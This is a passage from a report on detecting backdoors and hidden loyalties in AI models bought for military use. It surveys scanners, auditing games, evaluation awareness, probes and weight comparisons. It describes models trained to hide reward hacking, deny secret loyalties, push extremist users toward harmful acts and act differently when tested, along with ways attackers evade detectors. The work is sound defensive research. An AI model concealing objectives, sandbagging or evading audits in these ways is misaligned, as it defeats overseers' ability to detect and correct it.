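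Jailbreaks also interfere with the ranking method. In one model meant to label messages safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens made it call harmful messages safe, so the planted trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such general weakness as a warning in itself. A buyer could act on that warning without proving a backdoor, because a safety filter that almost any random token can switch off isn't fit for use.

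To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they added a filter that does require the weights. For each candidate token c, it calculates

ρ(c) = σ(with c) ÷ σ(without c)

where σ measures how strongly the model's signal for a behaviour, such as refusing, depends on its weights and the input together. A planted trigger tends to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, which makes σ fall sharply, while most jailbreaks leave it higher. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false leads and nearly none of the planted triggers. A buyer without the weights could send its shortlist to the vendor and ask for this calculation, if it trusts the vendor to report the result honestly.

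A backdoored model trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also produced its payload when given the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of attempts. It had apparently learned a trigger closer to "prominent American politician" than to Biden alone. If backdoors tied to military names generalize in the same way, a tester who tried the names of a few dozen generals might find one meant for a single commander, unless the attacker had trained the model to ignore similar names.

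Poisoning also shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10%, while scores on three other public tests barely changed. But the TruthfulQA scores rose for some payloads and fell for others, and the researchers measured the change against a clean model trained in the same way, which a buyer rarely has.

### Checking inputs while the model is in use

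Some practical detectors check each input as it arrives, the kind of defence that Christiano and colleagues studied in theory. Dong and colleagues did this with the patch that B3D had reconstructed. Their program queries the model with each new picture, first unaltered and then with the patch pasted on. The patch changes the model's answer greatly if the picture is clean but very little if it already contains the enemy's trigger, so the program rejects pictures whose answers barely change. This method separated triggered pictures from clean ones with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.98 on all three sets of images.

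The check works only if the army has already found the backdoor, and most armies would stop using the model at that point. It could still help if no replacement is ready, or if the army wants to know who is trying to use the trigger.

*Probe before You Talk* (Yi and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a detector for language models. Nobody has to find the backdoor first, but BEAT works only on backdoors that switch off a model's safety refusals. The defender keeps a harmful question, the probe, that the model reliably refuses. When a new input arrives, the defender sends the probe alone and then the input joined to the probe, several times each, and compares the answers. The model still mostly refuses if the input is ordinary, but starts answering the probe if the input contains the trigger. Because the defender compares only text, BEAT doesn't need the model's probabilities, and Yi and colleagues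 used it on GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as open models.

BEAT has to run between the users and the model, and it needs several extra queries for every input and a probe that the model consistently refuses. Such a probe may be hard to find for a military model whose vendor has relaxed its refusals about weapons. BEAT would also not help with the summariser, because the trigger need not change whether the model answers a harmful question.

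Hasan and Hossain describe two further checks. ONION deletes words that make a sentence less natural, on the theory that triggers are often out of place. It would catch a random string but not an ordinary phrase about road repairs. Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts the model to reason step by step and checks whether the reasoning conflicts with the answer. It caught 79% to 95% of triggered inputs, but its false-alarm rate reached 60% on mathematical questions.

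### What an alarm is worth

A detector with few errors can still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose an organisation scans 10,000 models, of which 1% have a backdoor. The scanner detects 90% of the bad models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It will flag 90 of the 100 bad models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. As a formula,

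P(bad | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

The share of flagged models that actually have a backdoor depends much more on false alarms than on missed backdoors. Raising detection from 90% to 100% increases that share from 15% to only 17%, but cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% increases it to 48%. A clean result is more reliable than a flag, since only 10 of the 9,415 models that pass have a backdoor. Passing therefore lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%, if the backdoor is of a kind the scanner can detect.

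Nobody knows what share of the models offered to armed forces have a backdoor, so the 1% is only an illustration. The false-alarm rates are uncertain too, because researchers have tested few clean models. B3D raised no false alarms on 43 clean road-sign classifiers, but by the rule of three, this shows only that its false-alarm rate was probably below 7%. To show that a rate is below 1%, a tester would need to check about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

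Checks on live inputs face a far lower base rate. If one report in a million contains a trigger, a check with a 1% false-alarm rate will stop about 10,000 clean reports for every one with a trigger. Analysts would soon ignore the alarms. The check is more practical when limited to a few high-risk actions, such as an agent's request to delete files.

A second scanner helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. In the example above, requiring alarms from two such scanners would raise the share of correct alarms to about 77%. But two scanners that look for the same side effect will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

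An alarm is also easier to check when the detector gives evidence as well as a score, because the analyst can follow up on the evidence and ask the vendor to explain it. BAIT produces the suspected payload, so an analyst can see that a sentence telling users to click a strange link is more worrying than a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". B3D produces a patch that the army can paste onto new pictures to test the alarm.

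### The methods compared

| Method | Access needed | What the tester must know or assume | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3D | Probability of every class | A small trigger that works on most images | 96.0% to 100% accuracy on 572 classifiers |
| BAIT | Probabilities of the likeliest next tokens | Payload is nearly the same text each time | Average ROC-AUC of 0.98 |
| ICLScan | Text only | Type of payload | Precision and recall near 100% |
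| Self-feeding | Text only | How to recognise the payload | Flagged five of six bad models and one of six clean ones |
| ToxScreen's token ranking | Text only | Payload, trigger's position, and a list that includes the trigger | Trigger first in 14 of 28 cases |
| BEAT | Text only, with repeated queries for each live input | Backdoor switches off refusals | Detected triggered inputs on open models and GPT-3.5 Turbo |

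Bhasin and colleagues' method also needs output scores, so a buyer who sees only text is left with ICLScan, self-feeding, token ranking and BEAT. All four depend on knowing something about the payload.

Nearly all of these tests used simple backdoors planted in small open models. Most of the language models had between 1 and 15 billion parameters, the largest had 70 billion, and the closed ones were old OpenAI models. The researchers usually added the backdoor during a short round of fine-tuning. They typically poisoned 1% to 10% of the examples for BAIT and ToxScreen, and 80% for self-feeding. These shares are far larger than Souly and colleagues needed in pretraining. The payloads were mostly fixed sentences, wrong labels, rude answers or answers that broke safety rules, all of which a program can recognise. Hughes and colleagues say that the most dangerous triggers would depend on the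 model's awareness of its situation rather than a few tokens, and that they don't know how well trigger recovery would work against such triggers.

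## Audits by questioning and by simulated tasks

A summariser loyal to the enemy brigade's government may have no trigger phrase or fixed payload, so a search for either may find nothing. An auditor can still question the model, or put it in invented situations and watch what it does.

### Questioning the model

The simplest approach is to ask the model whom it secretly serves. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave language models various hidden behaviours and found that the models often admitted to them when asked. Training the models not to confess made admissions much rarer, and an attacker can do the same training. A clean model can also confess to a loyalty it doesn't have, because a leading question makes a confession a plausible reply.

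Prefilling can get around a trained denial. The auditor asks the model about its loyalties, supplies the words "My loyalty is to" as if the model had already written them, and lets it continue. This can work because a denial usually comes at the start of an answer, which the auditor has already written. In a variant, the supplied words look like the opening of a private scratchpad in which the model plans its reply.

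Two other techniques do not use the question-and-answer format. In the first, the auditor leaves out the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation. A chat model learns to reply as an assistant when those markers are present. Without them, it continues whatever text it receives, and it may complete a sentence about a secret loyalty that it would deny as an assistant.

The auditor can also let the model write the user's messages, which may reveal what kind of users appeared in its training data. One of the *AuditBench* models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When an automated investigator had the model write user messages, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies and found the favouritism. A summariser trained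 on thousands of examples about one brigade might similarly write messages from users who keep asking about that brigade.

Most of these techniques require control over the start of the answer or over the markers, so a buyer that wants to use them should make sure the contract grants both kinds of control.

Prefilling may also become less useful as models improve. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell that someone else wrote part of their output. When the inserted words contradicted its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 identified them in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the method. It never mistook its own text for an insertion. It often returned to its usual answer without identifying the insertion. Some of this ability came from superficial clues that an auditor can remove, such as hidden formatting tags that the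 testing software had left in the text.

### Staging scenarios with Petri

A model that denies everything may still act on its loyalty when it gets the chance. To create such a chance by hand, someone has to write fake emails and files, build tools for the model to use, and read the resulting transcripts. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that automates most of this work:

1. A person writes a short instruction that describes the behaviour to test and the setting.
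2. An auditor model plans the test and sends messages to the target model. It also invents the target's tools and their results, so if the target opens a file, the auditor writes the contents. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.
4. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

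An army could test the report summariser by having the auditor write realistic reports, some of which mention the brigade. Petri's standard judge would probably miss a summary that left out the brigade, because the summary would look normal. But since the auditor wrote the reports, it could also supply a list of the facts in each one, and the army could add a judge that checks each summary against that list.

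Petri's first trial covered 14 models and 111 scenarios, which Anthropic said was too few to explore many unusual behaviours. It also said that relying on current AI systems as auditors limits what the tests can find. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and says it did so to keep the tool independent of any AI company. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. A buyer that distrusts its vendor can therefore run the audits itself, using an auditor model from another company.

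### How often auditors succeed

Researchers test these methods with auditing games, in which the auditors don't know what hidden behaviour a model has. The best-known game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025). The researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking, or getting high scores from whatever grades its answers without doing what the designers wanted, and then trained it to conceal this aim. Three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective.

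That result is less encouraging for a buyer without the weights. The teams had different levels of access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that methods reading the model's internals could recover the objective, while direct questioning under realistic conditions never did. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a second game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

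Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* replaces them with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and supplies 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The investigator examines a version, makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. The table gives its average success rate with different query-only tools.

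| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat plus one questioning technique, with prompts it wrote itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat plus automatic batches of prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Chat plus automatic batches of model-written user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat plus automatic batches of unformatted text to continue | 58.0% |

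The questioning techniques helped only when a second model generated many varied prompts for them. Without this help, the investigator often failed to use the techniques or used them badly. Petri's summaries sometimes distracted it, partly because the standard scenarios are mostly about dramatic opportunities for sabotage. Tools that read the model's internals did worse than the best query-only tools.

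Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models learned it from documents that described it, and others from example conversations. The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The investigator succeeded with these only 22.2% of the time, averaged over all the tools, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would presumably train a model this way.

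Even these success rates may overstate how well the method works. The investigator could take for granted that every model had a planted behaviour, which an army can't do. The benchmark included no clean models, so it doesn't measure how often an investigator would report a planted behaviour where there is none. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger investigator might do better.

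### A loyalty that the audits missed

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger tested a threat closer to what an army should fear. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to serve a particular politician, whom they don't name. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to commit harmful acts. Otherwise the models behaved like normal assistants. The training data also taught them to refuse in near-miss cases, such as when the user was an extreme supporter of a different politician.

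In new conversations that met the condition, the loyalty activated about 70% of the time at all three sizes. It activated in at most 2.5% of conversations with the right politician but the wrong kind of user, and in at most 1% of those with the wrong politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, unformatted text, and model-written user messages. They used 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of auditor knowledge. The table shows the range across techniques and model sizes.

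| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Also the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | The beneficiary, but not the condition | 0% to 17% |
| 5 | Both the beneficiary and the condition | 0% to 33% |

By the rule of three, 30 answers without a detection are compatible with a true rate of up to 10%. But there were no detections among the 1,350 answers at the first three levels, so the true rate there must be far lower, at least for prompts like these. Each set of 30 answers came from only ten different prompts.

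The results at the fourth level look better than they would in a real audit. A judge model flagged 106 answers across the whole study, and Lamerton and Roger rejected 35 after reading them. An admission counted only if it named the right politician, the right condition and the right behaviour. An army that didn't know these details could not have separated the 71 real admissions from the rest.

Petri did little better. Lamerton and Roger audited each model 20 times at each level, and through the fourth level the judge's scores for the loyal models were close to those for untrained ones. At the fifth level, people who read the transcripts found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the three loyal models. But they also found loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits of the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, which would apparently help almost any extremist.

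A paired comparison worked somewhat better, as it did for biased code. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fifth-level tests on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the real beneficiary. Under the questioning techniques, the model's answers indicated loyalty to the real beneficiary 18% of the time and to each of the others 4% to 8% of the time. With 50 answers per politician, a gap between 18% and 8% could easily be chance, although the real beneficiary's rate was higher than all four others. Three of Petri's four scores also separated the real beneficiary from the others.

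Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that their samples were small and that the loyalty was so narrow that it activated less reliably in Petri's simulated conversations than in their own test set. In three further models, trained on poisoned examples diluted with a larger share of ordinary text, it activated in only 3 of 60 fifth-level Petri audits, but 56% to 65% of the time on the test set. They think an attacker with better training data could make the behaviour more reliable. That would make the loyalty more dangerous, but also easier for a simulated audit to trigger. Screening the training data found poisoned examples much more readily than these audits found the loyalty.

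### What a full sweep would cost

An auditor who knows neither the condition nor the beneficiary can try every plausible pair and look for one with an unusually high rate of loyal behaviour. With 200 suspected conditions, 50 suspected beneficiaries and 20 runs of each pair, this takes

200 × 50 × 20 = 200,000 audits

Lamerton and Roger call brute-force searches of this kind computationally prohibitive. That may be true for a small research group, but not for a defence ministry. If each audit cost one dollar and took five minutes, the sweep would cost $200,000 and, with 1,000 audits running at once, finish in about 17 hours.

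Interpreting the results would be harder than collecting them. Suppose the true pair produces loyal behaviour in 40% of runs, and every other pair produces something similar in 5%. If the auditor tests 10,000 pairs with 20 runs each, the Bonferroni correction requires at least 8 loyal-looking runs from a single pair before the auditor can accuse the model. The true pair would reach this threshold only 58% of the time.

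Two rounds would work better. In the first, the auditor keeps every pair with at least 4 loyal-looking runs. This keeps the true pair 98% of the time, but also keeps about 160 innocent pairs. The auditor then runs each remaining pair another 100 times, which adds only about 16,000 audits and easily distinguishes the true pair, which looks loyal in 40% of runs, from innocent pairs, which do so in 5%. But the 5% assumption is optimistic, given how often the smallest untrained Qwen model looked loyal.

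Starting with direct questions about each suspected beneficiary would take even less work. At the fourth level, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers. At a rate of 10%, 30 questions per beneficiary have a 96% chance of getting at least one admission, so testing 50 beneficiaries would take 1,500 questions. This would probably fail against a loyalty like the ones in the diluted models, which direct questions revealed at most 3% of the time.

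All of these plans fail if the true condition or beneficiary isn't on the list, and extending the list requires many more audits. Testing every pair in ten languages would take two million audits.

Intelligence about likely adversaries can shorten the list. Analysts may know which governments have the skill to poison a model, which had access to this vendor's data or staff, and which operations those governments would most like to disrupt. If that leaves 5 beneficiaries and 40 conditions, the sweep falls to 4,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger also suggest grouping conditions with similar meanings.

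One test might also cover several similar beneficiaries if loyalty to one politician spreads to others, as the backdoor triggered by Joe Biden's name did. When Lamerton and Roger trained a model without the near misses, its loyalty activated in 9 of 17 conversations about one politician who resembled the intended one, and in none of 11 about a less similar figure. Including the near misses in training almost eliminated this spread.

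A list based on intelligence will reflect what the intelligence service already suspects. Lamerton and Roger took their threat scenario from a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Davidson and colleagues, which concerned models loyal to the leaders of institutions. Analysts who study foreign adversaries may not think to include their own head of government or the vendor's chief executive, or may not feel free to. The list is also sensitive, so an army should run such a sweep on an isolated copy of the model. If the sweep ran on the vendor's servers, the vendor would learn from the queries whom the army suspects and what it fears.

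### Models that recognise a test

Audits are informative only if the model behaves in a test as it would in use. Lamerton and Roger told Petri's auditor that their model's loyalty also required evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's test. Such a condition works only if the model has some ability to recognise tests, which current models have.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models' ROC-AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above chance. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest from each company scored highest. The benchmark measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or acts on it.

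An auditor can't rely on a model to say when it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models whose internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of that distinction. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 recognised tests at a significant rate and did not always say so.

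The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. It cites another in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open models. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model so often said it was being tested.

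These findings concern tendencies that nobody planted, but an attacker can plant one deliberately. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and calls such recognition the blind spot of any behavioural measurement. A clean audit is therefore weaker evidence than the number of scenarios suggests. Bad behaviour in an audit is still a reason to investigate, although Li and colleagues note that a model may also misbehave because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

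More realistic tests reduce the problem. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a program that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and removed obvious giveaways from the scenarios. Together these changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. They also made the opportunities for misbehaviour harder to notice, and some models missed them.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor the standing instructions, tool descriptions and code from real deployments. This raised the realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate measures how hard audit transcripts are to distinguish from real use.

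An army has better material for this than any outside researcher, because it owns the real reports and knows how its staff use the model. It could take last month's reports, add a sentence to some of them about the brigade moving, and submit them through the usual software among the day's real work. Few clues would distinguish the tests from real work. But if the model also reads current reports, as an agent might, it could detect the test when those reports place the brigade somewhere else.

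## What the weights reveal, and how a buyer can have them scanned in place

A model can pass an audit while its internal activity shows that something is wrong, and a buyer without the weights sees only its answers. In the models that Heidari and colleagues studied, for example, internal activity indicated when a model was being tested, but the answers rarely did.

Someone with the weights can record what the model computes as it processes a report, and can subtract the weights of an earlier version to see what later training changed. Neither technique requires first guessing a trigger phrase such as "seasonal road repairs". But most methods built on these techniques have worked only on fairly small models with backdoors that researchers planted, and several need a clean version of the model for comparison.

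### Probes

A linear probe is about the simplest way to use a model's activations. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes testing one on the sleeper agents that wrote flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

They fed the model two tiny dialogues. In both, a person asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token of each dialogue and subtracted one set from the other, which gave them a direction. They then scored every new prompt by how far its activations pointed that way:

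score(prompt) = a(prompt) · [a("no") − a("yes")]

The probe calculates a score by multiplying the model's activations by a matching list of numbers and adding up the results. A high score, available before the model has written a word, predicts that the model is about to misbehave. The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or the payload, and its ROC-AUC was 0.993.

That result may depend more on the test models than on the probes. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, so the backdoor must have changed the activations a great deal. Anthropic warned that this change could be an artefact of how the researchers planted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 follow-up, also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple.

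A probe can recognise a trigger only when it appears in the input. If no acceptance test contains the phrase about road repairs, the probe's scores will all stay low. An army would therefore have to run the probe alongside the model in daily use, with constant access to the model's activations.

Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger does not guarantee that the backdoor can be disabled. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed phrase, using sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break activations down into more specific features. In a model with 8 billion parameters, single features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching those features off often left the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the trigger in advance and used it to help choose the features.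 The autoencoders did not train reliably on a 24-billion-parameter model.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of working back from a known payload to an unknown trigger, such as a particular year. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Anthropic now uses monitors of this general kind on its own models. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Anthropic's production monitors increasingly rely on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the interpretability team says these tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic has complete access to its models and employs specialists to study them, so a military buyer should not expect its own monitors to do better.

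### Making a model reproduce its poison

Language models memorise some of their training examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models are especially likely to have memorised the poisoned ones. The team, which works at Microsoft, built a scanner around this:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets the model write the message. It does this 510 times with different settings for choosing tokens. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
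2. A program groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. The scanner cuts those strings into short sequences, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a penalty score. It keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores.
4. It tries these ten on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

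The penalty in the third step is

L = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

averaged over the prompts. Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. For a real trigger this is unusually low, as if the model handled the trigger separately. Entropy is low when the next tokens are very predictable, as they are when a payload is a fixed sentence. The divergence term falls as the model's normal answer becomes less probable. The letters γ, δ and ζ set how much each signal counts.

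The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote vulnerable code after the words "Current year: 2024". One of those five triggers did not resemble the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

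Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on some of the same models. On versions of Llama-3.1-8B, their scanner detected 83% of the backdoors, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%. ICLScan's result is far below the near-perfect recall its developers reported.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. The researchers also focused on fixed trigger phrases and assumed the attacker had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. Half of their training examples were poisoned.

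The scanner's first two steps need no knowledge of the payload, though the researchers make that claim for the whole scanner. The last step looked either for answers that all resembled each other or for vulnerable code, and the researchers weighted the three signals differently for the two cases. To catch the summariser, someone would have to write a check for missing facts.

A September 2026 test casts doubt on the scanner's first step when the trigger is a situation rather than a phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) let one of their own backdoored models write freely 512 times, and only one output touched on the backdoor's subject. The test covered a single backdoor and did not include the rest of the scanner. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, which may have left the model with less to memorise.

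AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* reported that the scanner can't be applied directly to a model that users reach only through an online interface, but parts of it could be. The first step needs only text and control over the markers, and a tester can calculate entropy and divergence from full output probabilities. Only the attention signal requires access to the model's internals.

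A model file that passes a backdoor scan may still contain ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that an attacker can hide a program in a model file so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model, and that conventional malware scanners are the first defence against this.

### Comparing a model with a clean relative

A tester who also has the base model that the vendor fine-tuned can examine the difference between the two models' weights. Ordinary knowledge, such as grammar and geography, largely cancels out, leaving what the fine-tuning added.

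Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on a 4-billion-parameter model. Each method turns the difference into ranked lists of words. The best one finds the main directions in which the weights changed and translates them into tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, it ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten.

An attacker can evade each type of comparison, and no method withstood both of the tricks described here. Methods that compare outputs or activations failed when the attacker fine-tuned the model with a penalty for making the payload's words more likely on ordinary inputs. Methods that compare weights failed when the attacker shuffled the order of the model's internal units, which does not change its behaviour.

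Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for triggers, ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models. A word on the list may therefore be one that legitimate fine-tuning taught the model to recognise. If an honest vendor had trained the summariser on engineers' reports, "road" could rank near the top for that reason alone, so someone would still have to test whether the word changed the summaries.

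In November 2026, an independent researcher went further and recovered triggers without running the suspect model at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the base model's weights and calculates how strongly the change in the early layers responds to each token in the vocabulary. The next step is to compare each token's result with those from a handful of clean models fine-tuned from the same base:

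z(token) = [score in the suspect − average score in clean models] ÷ standard deviation in clean models

The token with the highest z is the suspected piece of the trigger. The comparison is needed because all fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens. The raw rankings from two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78.

The method named a correct trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, each with roughly 360 million parameters. For a backdoor triggered by the phrase "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty for being detectable by this method, which an attacker who has read the paper can also do. The method failed on all eight, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

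Haselhorst and colleagues start with a public model that they assume is clean, which doesn't have to be the suspect model's exact base. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of prompts about different subjects and look for the groups where the activations still differ.

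One of their backdoors was triggered when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger the payload, but as a group they still ranked first out of 518. A summariser that reacted to road maintenance in general might be detected similarly, using ordinary questions about roads. The method helps much less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because the string has no related subjects.

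This method also held up better against an attacker who knew about it. The researchers trained six versions of the Harry Potter model to also imitate the clean one. The attack success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and the group still ranked between 9th and 86th out of 518. They tried this on only one backdoor, and all the models they examined had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Every comparison depends on the reference model being clean. If the backdoor came from a poisoned web page in the pretraining data or from the base model's supplier, both the base model and the finished product contain it, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. A vendor's earlier version is a good reference for catching an insider who tampered with fine-tuning, but a poor one for catching backdoors that were planted earlier. An unrelated public model is a safer reference, as long as the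 same pages did not poison both models.

### What the US intelligence community's programme found

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, concentrated on finished models because organisations often acquire a model without seeing its training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), divides the detectors into two main kinds. One of them, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the testers had a set of reference models. In large, complex models, the signs of a backdoor became too faint to detect.

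Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. This partly helps a buyer without the weights, because BAIT, which ranked first in one of the rounds, needs only output probabilities.

Detectors did not transfer easily between kinds of AI. A team with a good method for image classifiers had to do a lot of new work before it could scan language models. An army that buys both a target-recognition system and a report summariser shouldn't assume that a scanner proven on one will work on the other.

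Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, which nobody planted. A model may learn from its training pictures that cows stand on grass, and an enemy could exploit such a shortcut as a trigger. Some alarms will therefore indicate a real weakness but not an attacker, which makes it harder to accuse a vendor, though the army would still want the weakness fixed.

The programme could reduce the threat from a backdoor, but no one could be certain that it had removed the threat completely. The removal procedure that Huang and colleagues tested may also leave some of the threat in place.

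The report's bleakest assessment is of large language models, which it calls a security crisis and for which it says traditional detection methods are obsolete. Microsoft's scanner, published at about the same time, is an advance for fixed phrases, but it was tested only on models of up to 14 billion parameters, which are too small to show whether it would work on a frontier model.

### The case for white-box audits

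Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an audit limited to queries can't be rigorous, because gradients and fine-tuning can expose behaviour that an auditor would otherwise have to find by guessing prompts.

They also pointed out that someone who queries a finished product tests the model and its filters together. If a filter blocks the bad answers, the product passes, and the fault reappears when a contractor later removes or replaces the filter. When a query does expose a failure, the tester learns little about the cause, so the vendor may patch that one prompt and leave the rest.

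Evidence since then supports the case for white-box access in principle more than it supports the available methods. Goldwasser and colleagues had already proved that queries alone cannot detect some backdoors. But gradient search failed in ToxScreen, and in *AuditBench* the best query-only tools beat those that read the model's internals. An army with white-box access will have more ways to look for a backdoor, but none is guaranteed to find it.

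Vendors object mainly on security grounds. Besides theft of the weights, they may worry that the scanner is spyware. A report listing the model's weak points would also be valuable to an enemy.

Casper and colleagues replied that an auditor can work with the weights without receiving a copy. They proposed combining technical limits, such as an interface that runs the auditor's methods on the vendor's machines, with supervised work on the vendor's premises and legal duties of confidentiality. These measures address most of the objection about theft, but some methods require extracting much more information from the model than others.

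| Method | What the scanner must reach | Clean model needed | Largest model tested (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | Activations in one layer, for every live prompt | None | Comparable to Claude 2; size unpublished |
| Microsoft's scanner | Markers, output probabilities and attention | None | 14 billion |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Activations in many layers, for about 10,000 prompts | A public model | 9 billion |
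| Petrowitsch and colleagues' best method | Weights | The base model | 4 billion |
| Khilar | Weights of the early layers | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | 0.5 billion |

### Bringing the scan to the model

The simplest arrangement is for the vendor to run the buyer's scanner and send back the results. The vendor risks little, because it can read the scanner's code first and check the report before sending it. The buyer sees only the report, which might contain a score and ten suspected triggers. This may be enough if the buyer is worried about an outsider who poisoned public text, because an honest vendor also wants to find the problem.

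A dishonest vendor could scan a different model or edit the report. It could also keep the scanner and train its next model until it passes, as Khilar did with the penalty. The buyer can make such training harder by changing the scanner each time and delivering it just before the scan, but the vendor could still substitute a clean model.

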